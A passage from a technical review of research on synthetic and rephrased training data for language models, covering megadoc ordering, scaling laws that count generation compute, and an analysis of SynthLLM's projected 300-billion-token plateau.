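Kim and colleagues convert the drop in loss to data efficiency with a scaling law from their earlier work, loss = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23, where D is in billions of tokens. Under this law, losses of 3.55 and 3.41 correspond to about 0.35 billion and 0.51 billion tokens. The data efficiency is the ratio of the unrounded token counts, so the baseline would need 1.48 times as much natural text to reach the lower loss. This is an estimate from a fitted curve, since the team didn't train the baseline on more text.

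An efficiency of 1.48 is modest for so much generated text. The average rephrase is 708 tokens, so 32 per document come to 3.7 billion tokens. These replace about 96 million natural tokens, a rate of about 39 synthetic tokens for each natural one. The rate looks poor partly because the baseline already had most of the gains available from repetition.

The plateau is also hard to reconcile with Qin and colleagues' formula. At 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens, the formula gives a ceiling of about 300 corpora. The rephrases add up to fewer than 19, so they should have behaved almost like fresh text. The two studies differ in corpora, generators and tuning, and the ratio of 0.67 natural tokens per parameter is very low. Even so, the formula is a poor guide to where paraphrasing stops helping, because it greatly overestimates that point here and greatly underestimates it for SynPro.

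One possible reason for a plateau is that more capable models gain less from rewordings of text they have already trained on. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of different documents, which are the directions in which training on each document would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients of a document and its translation were no more alike than those of unrelated documents. They were much more similar in more capable models, so training on the translation would partly repeat the effect of training on the original.

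Kazdan and colleagues also searched large collections for documents with nearly the same meaning. In a corpus of 44 million rewritten web pages, the number of close matches began to exceed the expected trend at about a tenth of the size at which it did in natural text. However, they didn't train models on paraphrases. Their explanation implies that more capable models should benefit less from paraphrases, but Kim and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters benefited more than one with 300 million. Neither model can become very capable on 200 million tokens, though.

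### Joining the versions into long documents

Shuffling the rephrases hides the fact that 32 of them describe the same page. Kim and colleagues instead kept them together in a "megadoc", which they built in two ways.

Stitched rephrasing joins all the rephrases of a document and puts the original at the end. With 32 rephrases, the result averages about 24,000 tokens, nearly six times the model's 4,096-token context window. When the model predicts one version, its context usually includes parts of others. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first. The team suggests that reconstructing a detailed page from simpler summaries is harder and more instructive than the reverse.

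The other method, latent thoughts, lengthens the original document. The team cuts it into equal pieces, and at each cut the generator reads the text on both sides and writes the reasoning and background that lead from one to the other. The model then trains on the original pieces in order, with these passages between them. With 32 insertions, an average document becomes pieces of about 38 tokens separated by passages of about 424 tokens.

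| Method, at 32 generations per document | Synthetic tokens (billions) | Data efficiency | Synthetic tokens per natural token replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rephrases | 3.7 | 1.48 | 39 |
| Stitched rephrases | 3.7 | 1.64 | 29 |
| Latent thoughts | 2.2 | 1.80 | 14 |

The better megadoc method achieved a loss 0.02 lower than shuffled rephrases at 4 generations per document and 0.07 lower at 32. The gains were largest on long texts such as computer science papers, but they also appeared on documents of at most 621 tokens, so the models learned more than how to use a long context.

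### Why the plateau moved

Stitching only reorders the same rephrases, so it adds no text. It is more efficient because the model can train for longer before overfitting. With 32 shuffled rephrases, the best run made 16 passes over the natural stream, which supplied a quarter of the training tokens (3.2 billion of 12.8 billion). With either kind of megadoc, the best run trained on five times as many tokens in total, making 32 passes over the natural stream, which supplied a tenth of them (6.4 billion of 64 billion).

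To check this explanation, Kim and colleagues trained on megadocs with the settings that were best for shuffled rephrases. The megadocs still did better, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of generations. The ordering therefore gives a fixed benefit, and the longer training accounts for the rest.

The plateau at 32 shuffled rephrases therefore reflects how they were presented, not a limit on what a model can learn from the documents. Nobody knows where the new plateau is. Both megadoc runs at 32 generations ended at the edge of the search, which capped training at 32 passes and the synthetic stream's share at 90%, so a longer run might have done better.

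### Rewording or borrowed knowledge

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on far more than 200 million tokens. If its rephrases contain facts and language patterns from that training, the 300-million-parameter model is learning indirectly from a much larger corpus rather than making better use of a fixed one. In that case, a frontier developer with no larger corpus to draw on couldn't expect the same gain.

The natural documents contain enough information for a loss of 3.41. Kim and colleagues also trained several models on the natural text alone and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. They estimate that with unlimited models the loss would fall to 3.31. A single model trained with rephrases has a higher loss than that, so its improvement doesn't require outside knowledge. Adding rephrases to the ensemble lowered the estimated limit by at least another 0.12, and that further improvement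 could come from either the natural documents or outside knowledge.

Varying the form of a text can help even without a generator. Chai and Xiong split the same text into different tokens on each pass, which adds no information. Between 4 and 16 passes, the loss then rose by 0.054 bits per byte instead of 0.218. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explores other such changes made only during training. These methods are natural alternatives to paraphrasing because they take little compute. However, the large effect in Chai and Xiong's experiment is partly due to the lack of weight decay, while rephrasing improved on a baseline that already used strong weight decay.

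Larger generators know more, but above a minimum size they produce training data that is little better, which suggests that imported facts are not the main benefit. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found almost no gain from generators beyond 1 billion parameters for most rephrasing prompts. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which moving from an 8-billion-parameter generator to a 70-billion-parameter one made little difference, while a 1-billion-parameter one was too weak to be useful. The minimum size therefore differs between the two results.

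In the same earlier experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct repeatedly on 1.3 million tokens of articles raised its accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5%, while training it on 840 million tokens of its own rephrases of them raised accuracy by 16.6%. The model could not have added facts it didn't already have, so the new wordings must have helped it absorb the articles. The experiment used a small set of documents and a model that had already finished pretraining, so the size of the gain may not carry over to training from scratch.

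SynPro provides a more direct test, because its generator is trained with a reward for staying faithful to the source. The share of its reformatted texts that were faithful rose from 35% before this training to 96% after. For a model with 400 million parameters, SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repeated and unique data with the faithfulness reward, but 39% without it. This is hard to explain if the gains came mainly from outside facts, because enforcing faithfulness should then have reduced them. However, inaccurate additions may have done harm that hid some benefit from accurate ones.

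Kim and colleagues also argue that knowledge borrowed from the generator can't explain all of the gain, because their larger model gained more from the same generator even though it was less far behind it. This is weaker evidence, since a larger model overfits a small corpus more easily, so any additional text should help it more. A larger model can also store more of what the generator knows.

The evidence that the gains come from rewording is good for plain rephrases but much weaker for latent thoughts. There, the generator is told to include "any missing background knowledge", and Kim and colleagues say they are more concerned about borrowed knowledge with this method. Its efficiency of 1.80, the highest, is therefore the most likely to shrink without a stronger generator. For ordinary rewriting, Roberts and colleagues removed the source of outside knowledge by training generators only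 on the same 5-billion-token corpus as the final models. They still beat natural data alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters.

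## Counting the cost of generation, and whether a model can surpass its generator

Most of the experiments so far did not count the compute used to generate text. In practice, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between generating text and training. Roberts and colleagues included this division in a scaling law and tested whether a model can become better than the generator that wrote part of its training data.

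### A floor that depends on the mixture

Their law predicts the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. A fraction R of those tokens is rephrased text, and the rest comes from a corpus of T natural tokens:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the standard penalties for a finite model and finite data. Rephrased and natural tokens count equally towards D. E(R) replaces the fixed floor with one that depends on the synthetic fraction, and F is a penalty for repeating natural text.

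The floor is the entropy of the test text plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training mixture. To approximate this, Roberts and colleagues divide the test text into a part that natural data covers better and a part that rephrased data covers better:

E(R) = E0 - λn·ln(1 - (1-ρn)R) - λs·ln(ρs + (1-ρs)R)

Here λn and λs are the sizes of the two parts. The coefficient ρn measures how well rephrased text covers the first part compared with natural text, and ρs measures how well natural text covers the second part compared with rephrased text. If natural text hardly covers the second part, ρs is close to zero and the last term is large at R = 0. A little rephrased text then lowers the floor sharply, but as R grows, the first part becomes harder to learn and the floor rises again. If the test text has exactly the same distribution as the natural training text, the floor is lowest at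 R = 0.

The repetition penalty, adapted from the work of Lovelace and colleagues, is:

F = P·(1-R)^s·((1-R)D/T - 1)

The last bracket is the number of passes over the natural corpus beyond the first, and F is zero if there are none. The factor (1-R)^s makes repetition less harmful when the mixture contains more rephrased text.

The law assumes that rephrased text changes only the floor, not the exponents. To check this, Roberts and colleagues compared mixtures against natural text at nine compute budgets, the largest more than 3,000 times the smallest. The differences in loss fell on a single curve, with a typical error of 0.004 bits per byte. Statistical tests detected small departures from the assumption, but using the same model size for every mixture raised the loss by at most 0.0015 bits per byte. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* had found different exponents for different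 mixtures, though with wide uncertainty. The newer evidence suggests that a shared exponent is a good approximation when rephrased text is mixed with natural text.

### What a rephrased token costs

A generator with N_r parameters needs about 2N_r FLOPs to read each token of the source document and another 2N_r to write each token of the new version. Adding the usual 6ND for training gives the total budget:

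C = 6ND + 4·N_r·R·D

Dividing the second term by the first shows that generation costs 2R·N_r/(3N) times as much as training, regardless of how much text there is. For a generator with 1.7 billion parameters and a synthetic fraction of 32%, this gives:

| Model size | Cost of generation relative to training |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 363% |
| 290 million | 125% |
| 1 billion | 36% |
| 7 billion | 5% |
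| 22 billion | 1.6% |

This explains why the best synthetic fraction rises with compute in the team's fits, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to 32% at 10^22. If all the text is natural, the best model for the smaller budget has about 290 million parameters and trains on 1.7 billion tokens. If 32% of the text were rephrased, generation would use more than half the budget. Training on less text would then raise the model's loss by about 0.07 bits per byte, cancelling most of the 0.08 drop in the fitted floor. With a synthetic fraction of 5%, the reduction in training text would raise the loss by only 0.013, and the floor would still drop by about 0.07. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the reduction in text would raise the loss by just 0.0005, even with a synthetic fraction of 32%.

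The rise therefore doesn't mean that larger models learn more from rephrased text. If generation were free, the best fraction in this fit would be 33% at every budget, close to the 30% found in the earlier experiments with free generation.

The estimates for small budgets are less certain, because the team tested no fraction between zero and 10%. The fitted curve implies that 1% rephrased text would provide over 60% of the possible drop in the floor. This estimate depends on the assumed formula and on a fitted value of ρs at the lowest limit allowed.

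The formula for generation compute is also approximate. It assumes that a new version is as long as its source and that generating a token takes no more resources than reading one, which may be optimistic on real hardware. It counts all the generation compute toward one training run, although a developer could reuse the text for many models. It also omits the training of the generator, SmolLM2-1.7B, which took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, 11 times the compute budget of the largest run in the experiment.

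### The 22-billion-parameter run

The main experiment used natural text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. SmolLM2 had rewritten those pages as FAQs, tables, tutorials or mathematical problems. The test was Paloma, a benchmark that gives equal weight to the loss on each of 16 sources of text.

The team fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and used it to plan a run with 33 times more compute. The plan called for 21.9 billion parameters and 76 billion tokens, or only about 3.5 tokens per parameter. They trained four such models:

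| Synthetic fraction | Loss on Paloma (bits per byte) | Accuracy on question answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 59.4% |

The predicted best fraction did produce the lowest loss, which was within 1.1% of the forecast. That error is about twice the difference between the 32% and 50% mixtures. But all four models had losses 0.9% to 1.4% below the forecast, so the law predicted the differences between mixtures better than the losses themselves.

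A drop of 0.08 in loss is large for a model this size. The fitted law implies that a developer using only natural text would need about five times as many tokens, a larger model, and roughly 32 times the compute to match the best mixture. A second fit, which includes more of the runs, gives a token ratio of 12, with a 95% interval from 6 to 45. As in the earlier experiments with web text, the token ratio is much less certain than the difference in loss.

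Despite its better loss, the mixture scored only 0.3 percentage points higher than natural text on a set of question-answering benchmarks. The loss on correct solutions fell much further in mathematics, from 1.33 to 0.84, and in programming, from 1.04 to 0.59. However, these figures measure how well a model predicts a reference solution, not whether it can solve the problem or write a working program. Some of the gain may come from learning the format of worked answers. On TheoremQA, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the loss rose from 2.79 to 3.14 with a 50% mixture.

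The law was also less reliable for these tasks. When the team trained the model they predicted would be best for each task, its loss was higher than forecast by 4% for question answering, 14% for mathematics and 32% for programming. They suggest this is partly because they tuned the training settings on Paloma, which contains no mathematics and only one source of code.

### Where the gain comes from

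The results for the individual Paloma sources show that the gain is very uneven:

| Type of test text | Sources | Average drop in loss | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | 1 | 0.412 | 33% |
| Mixed collections (RedPajama and Dolma) | 2 | 0.122 | 20% |
| Social media and forums | 5 | 0.108 | 43% |
| Web pages, Wikipedia, news and scientific papers | 8 | 0.007 | 4% |

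The half of the sources most like ordinary web and reference text accounts for only 4% of the gain. On English text from C4, a widely used web corpus, the mixture was slightly worse than natural text alone (0.828 against 0.827).

This suggests that rephrased text mainly fills gaps in FineWeb-Edu. In a sample of 6,000 of its pages, essentially none of the lines were code and only 0.01% were headings. The rephrased versions contained far more code, though it made up at most 0.8% of lines. SmolLM2 had also trained on specialised collections of code and mathematics, so it could add material that the web pages lacked.

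The gains on social media are harder to explain, because a table or tutorial looks nothing like a forum post. Filtering for educational value removes most informal writing, so a model trained on the remaining pages may be poor at predicting short lines, unusual symbols and abrupt changes of topic. The rephrased text contains more lists and broken-up layouts, which may help. But code and formatting can't be the whole explanation, because when the team removed one type of line at a time from the rephrased text, the loss rose in every case, and it rose most when they removed ordinary prose.

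Separate fits for each source also suggest gap-filling. If the compute used for generation isn't counted, the best synthetic fraction would be about 89% for programming languages and 57% for RedPajama. For C4, Wikipedia and RefinedWeb, another web corpus, the best fraction was zero at every budget in the fitted range. Across the 16 sources, the best fraction tended to be higher where the natural-only model did worse, although with so few sources this could be chance. The best fraction was unrelated to how good the generator was on that source.

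If rephrasing mainly fills gaps, it should help less when the natural corpus has fewer of them. Roberts and colleagues tested this with DCLM, another filtered web corpus. Models trained only on natural data from DCLM had a lower loss than those trained only on FineWeb-Edu in all 77 comparisons. The best synthetic fraction they tested with DCLM was 10%, and the fitted optimum was 8%. The loss floor fell by 0.006, compared with 0.083 for FineWeb-Edu.

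These DCLM figures leave out the compute used for generation. The runs used models of 550 million and 669 million parameters, and for the smaller one, the compute needed to generate 8% of the text would outweigh the gain. At 10^22 FLOPs, the compute for generation would be negligible. If the gain stayed the same at that scale, the fitted curve for DCLM implies that it would match training on only about 1.1 times as many natural tokens, rather than five times. The large benefit in the main experiment therefore depends heavily on the choice of corpus, and the 32% figure isn't a general recommendation.

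### Is the model better than its generator?

The model trained on 32% rephrased text had a lower loss than its generator, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, on 10 of the 16 sources. It used less than a tenth of the generator's training compute, though its average loss was slightly higher, at 0.983 against 0.972.

Natural text and model size explain much of this. The new model has 13 times as many parameters as the generator, and the version trained only on natural text beat the generator on six sources. Adding rephrased text let the model beat the generator on four more, by margins of 0.002 to 0.008. The version trained only on rephrased text was worse than the generator on all 16 sources.

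The comparison also depends on which version of SmolLM2 is the baseline. The version that wrote the text had been instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests, which raised its average loss on Paloma from 0.943 to 0.972. The model trained on the 32% mixture beats the version from before that tuning on only three sources, two of Wikipedia articles and one of news. The earlier version is probably the better measure of how well the generator could predict natural text.

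A generator's ability therefore does not strictly limit a model that also trains on natural data. This agrees with the theory, in which a learner eventually surpasses its generator by training on natural samples. The advantage is also limited to some kinds of text. According to the fitted curves, a model needs about 5 × 10^21 FLOPs to match the instruction-tuned generator on question answering, 2.5 × 10^22 on Paloma as a whole, 6 × 10^22 on mathematics and 4 × 10^23 on programming. The last figure is almost four times the compute used to train the generator.

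### A generator trained on the same corpus

A frontier developer may have no stronger model to generate its data. To imitate that situation, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters, each with its own generator of the same size, trained for one pass over the corpus. To teach the generators to follow instructions, they fine-tuned them on 4,000 rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. The rewrites totaled 7 million tokens, about 0.14% of the corpus's size.

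The resulting text was often poor. When two other models judged the rewrites, they preferred no generator's to SmolLM2's more than 39% of the time. One mathematics problem contained the step 62 × 5 = 252, and a table of advice on sore throats included "Remove tonsils if sore throat is caused by bacteria", which the original page did not recommend.

Even so, the rewrites helped. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model on a total budget equal to 24 passes over the natural corpus. Each rephrased token uses two thirds more of the budget than a repeated natural one, because it has to be generated first, so models with more rephrased text train on fewer tokens.

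| Synthetic fraction | Training tokens (billions) | Passes over natural text | Loss on Paloma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 24 | 1.512 |
| 47% | 91 | 9.7 | 1.178 |
| 71% | 81 | 4.7 | 1.165 |
| 100% | 72 | 0 | 1.264 |

Training for 24 passes over the natural corpus causes severe overfitting, so the fairest comparison is with the best natural-only run at any budget. Under the fitted law, that run reaches a loss of about 1.23 after three passes. Rephrasing therefore lowers the best achievable loss by roughly 0.06. Surpassing the generator is weak evidence for rephrasing here, because further training on the natural corpus would also achieve this.

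The best tested fraction for this model rose from 13% at a budget of three passes to 71% at 24 passes, because natural text loses value with repetition. In the main experiment, the reason was that generation took less compute relative to training as the model grew, but here the generator and the model are always the same size. At the largest budgets, the best mixture still included only about four or five passes over the natural corpus, and the rest of the compute went into new rewrites. According to the fitted law, limiting repetition this way cuts the repetition penalty at 24 passes from about 0.40 to 0.005.

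The best loss was still falling slightly at the end of the experiment, from about 1.169 at a budget of 21 passes to 1.165 at 24. With the synthetic share held at 47%, the loss rose from 1.175 to 1.178, so more compute still helped if the developer also increased that share. The law, fitted to budgets of up to 18 passes, predicted that 47% would be best at both budgets. At 24 passes, using 47% gave a loss 1.14% above the best.

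The experiment may exaggerate the benefit because the team chose their training settings using a small model on 2.5 billion tokens and didn't retune them for heavy repetition. Earlier studies had found that stronger regularisation lets a model make many more useful passes over the same data. The gain also varied by task. On mathematics and programming, mixtures beat natural text at every budget. On question answering, natural text alone was best for the 3-billion-parameter model up to six passes, and for the 550-million-parameter model at all but one budget.

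The generators also had some outside knowledge. Changing the instruction-tuning recipe for the 1-billion-parameter generator lowered the final models' loss by another 0.046 on average, and programming languages and RedPajama accounted for 80% of that drop. A small amount of outside training can evidently help fill gaps in the corpus, so the 7 million tokens from GLM-5.2 may explain part of the original gain too.

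A more capable generator made little difference in mixtures. With the best mixture at each budget, switching the 1-billion-parameter model to text from the 3-billion-parameter generator closed at most 22% of the gap between the two model sizes. With rephrased text alone, at a budget of 12 passes, the switch closed 52%.

### Writing related documents instead of rewriting

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, avoided outside rewrites altogether. Their method has three steps:

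1. Find pairs of documents in the corpus that are about similar things, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it.
2. Take a model already trained on the corpus and train it further to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Give it documents from the whole corpus, and have it write new related ones.

An outside model measured the similarity between documents, but it wrote no text. The generator wrote new documents rather than paraphrases. Given a forum thread about coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and a promotional article comparing the city's coffee with New York's.

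The team compared three models trained on the same total number of tokens. The baseline repeated a fixed corpus 20 times. The second trained on the same corpus and on synthetic documents, using each synthetic document once. The third, which they call the oracle, had access to much more natural text.

| Model and corpus | Synthetic tokens (billions) | Baseline accuracy | Gain with synthetic text | Gain with more natural text |
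|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 75 | 47.7% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 125 | 55.4% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 250 | 58.3% | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The gains are in percentage points, averaged over six question-answering benchmarks. Synthetic text provided 42%, 48% and 58% of the improvement that more natural text did. In the two larger experiments, the oracle had 482 billion unique tokens instead of the full trillion. But in a smaller test, repeating natural text twice worked about as well as using only fresh text.

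The results look less impressive when measured by loss. In the smallest experiment, synthetic documents achieved about half of the oracle's improvement in perplexity on held-out web text. With the larger corpus, they achieved only about 17% of it for the 3-billion-parameter model and 29% for the 6-billion-parameter model. Individual benchmarks were also noisy. On one, the 6-billion-parameter model improved more with synthetic text than with additional natural text.

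Yang and colleagues count only training tokens, which leaves out the compute used for generation. Under the formula from Roberts and colleagues, generation would add about 25% to the compute in the first experiment, 8% in the second and 17% in the third. These figures exclude the compute used to find the pairs and train the generator. The baseline also made 20 passes with the same settings throughout, and it might have done better with fewer passes or stronger regularisation.

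The synthetic documents became more accurate as the generators improved. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of them in the first experiment, 8.7% in the second and 6.5% in the third, compared with 1.8% of natural documents. The share of synthetic documents unrelated to their source fell from 25.6% to 6.0%.

Neither this gain nor the one from same-size generators fits the lookup-table model, in which a learner gains nothing from a generator trained on the same samples. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training treats documents separately and misses many connections between them. To write a related document, the generator has to infer what it shares with the original, and the next model can then learn that connection from the generated text. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the simpler possibility that training on varied text works better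 than repeating the same text 20 times.

They also didn't fit a scaling law. The method doesn't work with very small models, whose output may be incoherent, and each new corpus size requires another search for pairs and a new generator. Three experiments are too few to show whether the synthetic documents change the exponent or only lower the loss by a constant factor.

### Does paraphrasing fail above 7 billion parameters?

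The 22-billion-parameter result from Roberts and colleagues conflicts less than they suggest with the projection by Qin and colleagues that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters.

Qin and colleagues state the projection in two ways. In their introduction, they write that paraphrasing is ineffective for models of at least 7 billion parameters *or* for large amounts of natural text, meaning at least four times the usual compute-optimal amount. Later they write *and*, which requires both conditions. The 22-billion-parameter model was trained on far less than four times the compute-optimal amount, so its result contradicts only the first version.

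The studies also test different uses of paraphrases. Qin and colleagues add them to a fixed natural corpus, while the 22-billion-parameter experiment replaces about 24 billion of 76 billion fresh natural tokens with rephrased ones. Replacement is the harder test. Under the token-effectiveness law, a paraphrased token is never worth more than one fresh token, so the law can't predict an improvement from replacement. But replacement did improve results on Paloma, so this limit is wrong when the test includes text that the natural corpus covers poorly.

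But Qin and colleagues tested their models on held-out text from the same corpus as their training data. For such text, the law from Roberts and colleagues also puts the lowest floor at a synthetic fraction of zero. Paraphrases could still make up for a shortage of natural data, but they couldn't fill gaps in the natural text, because it would have none relative to the test. Most of the gain on Paloma therefore has little bearing on the projection.

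The results on ordinary web pages are more relevant. If the 24 billion rephrased tokens had been worthless, the model would in effect have trained on only 52 billion tokens, and its loss would have risen by about 0.012 according to the fitted law. Under the formula from Qin and colleagues, those tokens would be worth about 8 billion fresh ones, and loss would have risen by about 0.007. Loss actually rose by 0.001 and 0.003 on two samples of C4 and fell by 0.007 on RefinedWeb. On average, the rephrased tokens were worth about as much as fresh natural ones. This is only weak evidence against a low ceiling for large models, because it rests on differences of a few thousandths between single runs and on constants fitted to Paloma as a whole.

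Roberts and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for a direct test of the token-effectiveness law against their own, but the appendix extrapolates their own law to unlimited compute and doesn't include that test.

Their experiment with a fixed corpus is closer to Qin and colleagues' design, but it doesn't contradict the formula. For a 3-billion-parameter model with only 1.7 natural tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that paraphrases could be worth up to 3.9 times the corpus, so it also predicts a substantial gain. Yang and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model is a stronger challenge. It had about 8 natural tokens per parameter, where the formula caps the value of paraphrases at 14% of the corpus, yet synthetic text still did better than repeating the corpus for 20 passes. However, the synthetic documents weren't paraphrases, so the paraphrasing formula may not apply to them.

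None of the three teams ran a direct test. Such a test would add paraphrases to a fixed corpus with around 20 natural tokens per parameter, train a model of at least 7 billion parameters on it, and measure the loss on held-out text from the same corpus.

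## Synthetic data alone in continued training, and the reported plateau near 300 billion tokens

A widely quoted claim is that the benefits of synthetic data level off at around 300 billion tokens. The figure comes from the 2025 paper on SynthLLM by Qin and colleagues. They took language models that had already been pretrained, trained them further on at most 4.5 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics problems, and extrapolated from a curve fitted to the results.

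### How SynthLLM makes its problems

SynthLLM recombines concepts from web documents into new questions, starting with about 520,000 mathematical documents from FineWeb-Edu. A large Mistral model writes about a third of the questions by copying questions from a document or adding similar ones, a third by combining concepts from one document, and a third by combining concepts from several. For the questions that draw on several documents, the system chooses concepts by a short random walk, moving between concepts that occur in the same document, then gives the model the two documents that best match the chosen concepts.

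Another open model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, answered the questions. The team didn't verify the answers. After they removed duplicates and questions that overlapped with the tests, they had 7.4 million examples, or about 14 per document.

Recombining concepts is meant to get more out of each document. To test this, the team generated up to 150 questions from each of only 2,000 documents. With this method, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model was still rising at 300,000 questions. Rephrasing existing questions, or adapting them to different fictional people, had stopped improving accuracy by then.

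### What the team measured

The main experiment used three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The team trained each on sets of 100,000 to 7.4 million examples, with three passes over each set, and measured the error rate on MATH, a test with problems at five levels of difficulty. After training on all 7.4 million examples, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 60.0% correctly and the 8-billion-parameter model 71.3%, compared with 66.1% for Meta's own instruction-tuned model with 70 billion parameters.

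These are good results for fine-tuning, but they provide little evidence about pretraining. Qin and colleagues describe their work as data generation for the "post-training phase" and leave pretraining for the future. Yet in their abstract they call synthetic data a reliable alternative to natural pretraining text, a claim they didn't test. They also have no curve for natural mathematics text, so the experiment can't show whether synthetic problems scale better or worse than natural text.

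### The rectified scaling law

The team fitted this formula separately to each model:

L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

Here L is the error rate on MATH and D is the number of synthetic tokens. Without D_l, this would be the standard formula for a model of fixed size, and it would predict infinite error as D approached zero, even though the model can already solve some problems. With D_l, the predicted error before any synthetic training is B/D_l + E. Extra data makes little difference while D^β is much smaller than D_l, and the curve behaves like an ordinary power law once D^β is much larger.

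Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced the formula in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*. They fine-tuned 30 models on translation, summarisation and instruction following, with 200 to 1.6 million examples. When they plotted loss against data on logarithmic scales, the curve began almost flat and then steepened into a straight line. The standard formula can't produce a curve that steepens in this way. Adding D_l reduced the average fitting error from 0.036 to 0.007.

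Lin and colleagues call D_l the "pre-learned data size" because it represents what the model has already learned about the task in pretraining. The formula adds D_l to D^β rather than to D, so it isn't literally a number of tokens. Lin and colleagues fitted the law to loss, whereas the SynthLLM team applied it to the share of wrong answers.

### The forecast

The table shows the accuracy that the fitted curves predict for larger datasets. Only the first row contains measurements.

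| Synthetic tokens (billions) | Multiple of the largest dataset tested | Accuracy, 3 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (measured) | 1 | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| 50 | 11 | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 250 | 56 | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| 300 | 67 | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1,000 | 222 | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4,000 | 889 | 84.4% | 83.2% |

Even in the forecast, the gains shrink smoothly, with no abrupt change at 300 billion tokens. For the smaller model, each doubling of the data adds about 4.4 points between 10 billion and 50 billion tokens, 2.5 points between 50 billion and 250 billion, and 1.3 points between 250 billion and 1,000 billion. The team judged that the gains had become small by 300 billion.

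The abstract also states that the 8-billion-parameter model "peaks at 1T tokens" while the 3-billion-parameter model needs 4 trillion. But a curve of this form approaches a ceiling without ever peaking. According to the figures in the table, the ceiling is about 84% for the larger model and 86% for the smaller one. The larger model comes within a little over one point of its ceiling at roughly 1 trillion tokens, and the smaller one does so at roughly 4 trillion.

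Those ceilings are a good reason to distrust the forecast. In the forecast, the smaller model overtakes the larger one at 1 trillion tokens, by 83.1% to 82.6%, and exceeds the larger model's ceiling at 4 trillion. A model with fewer parameters is unlikely to have a higher ceiling when both learn from the same problems, so at least one of the ceilings is probably wrong. This also undermines the claim that larger models need less synthetic data, since the larger model reaches its ceiling sooner partly because that ceiling is lower.

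The measurements barely constrain the accuracy ceiling. Reconstructed from the forecasts, the curve for the larger model has an exponent of about 0.51 and an error floor of 16%, and its error falls from 59% with 100,000 examples to 31% with 7.4 million. A second curve with an exponent of 0.35 and a floor of only 5% stays within about 0.3 points of the first over that range, but predicts an accuracy of 90% at 1 trillion tokens. The data can't distinguish between the two, since the reconstructed curve itself is about two points away from the accuracy measured with the full dataset. The team checked its forecast only over the step from 3.2 million to 7.4 million examples, little more than a doubling.

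Reaching 300 billion tokens would take about 490 million problems of average length, or roughly 950 per source document. The forecast depends on these being as varied and useful as the first 14 from each document. The real plateau could come well before 300 billion tokens if the problems became repetitive, or much later if the floor is lower than the fitted value.

Microsoft Research Asia's post announcing the work, *SynthLLM*, lists the plateau at 300 billion tokens as a key finding but doesn't mention that it is an extrapolation.

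### Learning a small collection of documents

Other researchers have measured how a model's accuracy grows when it is trained on synthetic text based on a small set of documents. They use continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on next-token prediction with new text.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) started with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. Its method, EntiGraph, uses GPT-4 to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to write about how two or three of them are related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the size of the original collection. The team trained Llama 3 8B on this text, along with some ordinary pretraining data, then tested it with multiple-choice questions about the original texts, which it could not consult.

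Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, and each doubling of the number of synthetic tokens added about the same number of points. Training on the original books made the model slightly worse, and paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph. GPT-4, which generated the synthetic data, scored only 51.3% from memory, so the trained model's gains can't all have come from what GPT-4 already knew about the books.

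Yang and colleagues explain the curve with a simple model in which knowledge is a network. Each source document states some direct links between entities, such as A to B and B to C. A synthetic data generator picks two entities at random and, if a chain of links connects them, writes a document stating the links from the first entity to every other entity on the chain. The language model memorises every link in its training documents, so it can learn the link from A to C, which no source document states.

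The share of links known after t synthetic documents is approximately:

p + C·(1 - Σ μ(k)·(1 - a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of pairs stated in the source, and C is the share that a chain connects. A fraction μ(k) of the connected pairs has a chance a_k of appearing in each new document. Accuracy first grows linearly, because almost every document adds something new. As the model learns the common pairs, the remaining ones appear less and less often, and growth becomes roughly logarithmic. Accuracy levels off at p + C, when the model has learned everything that follows from the source. In a large network where each entity has two outgoing links on average, C is about 63%, so more than a third of all pairs cannot be learned however much text the generator writes.

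This ceiling is real, but it depends on the source documents. It would rise if the developer added a book that connected previously separate parts of the network. The model leaves out the generator's errors and any knowledge the generator adds from its own training.

### How far the logarithmic growth continues

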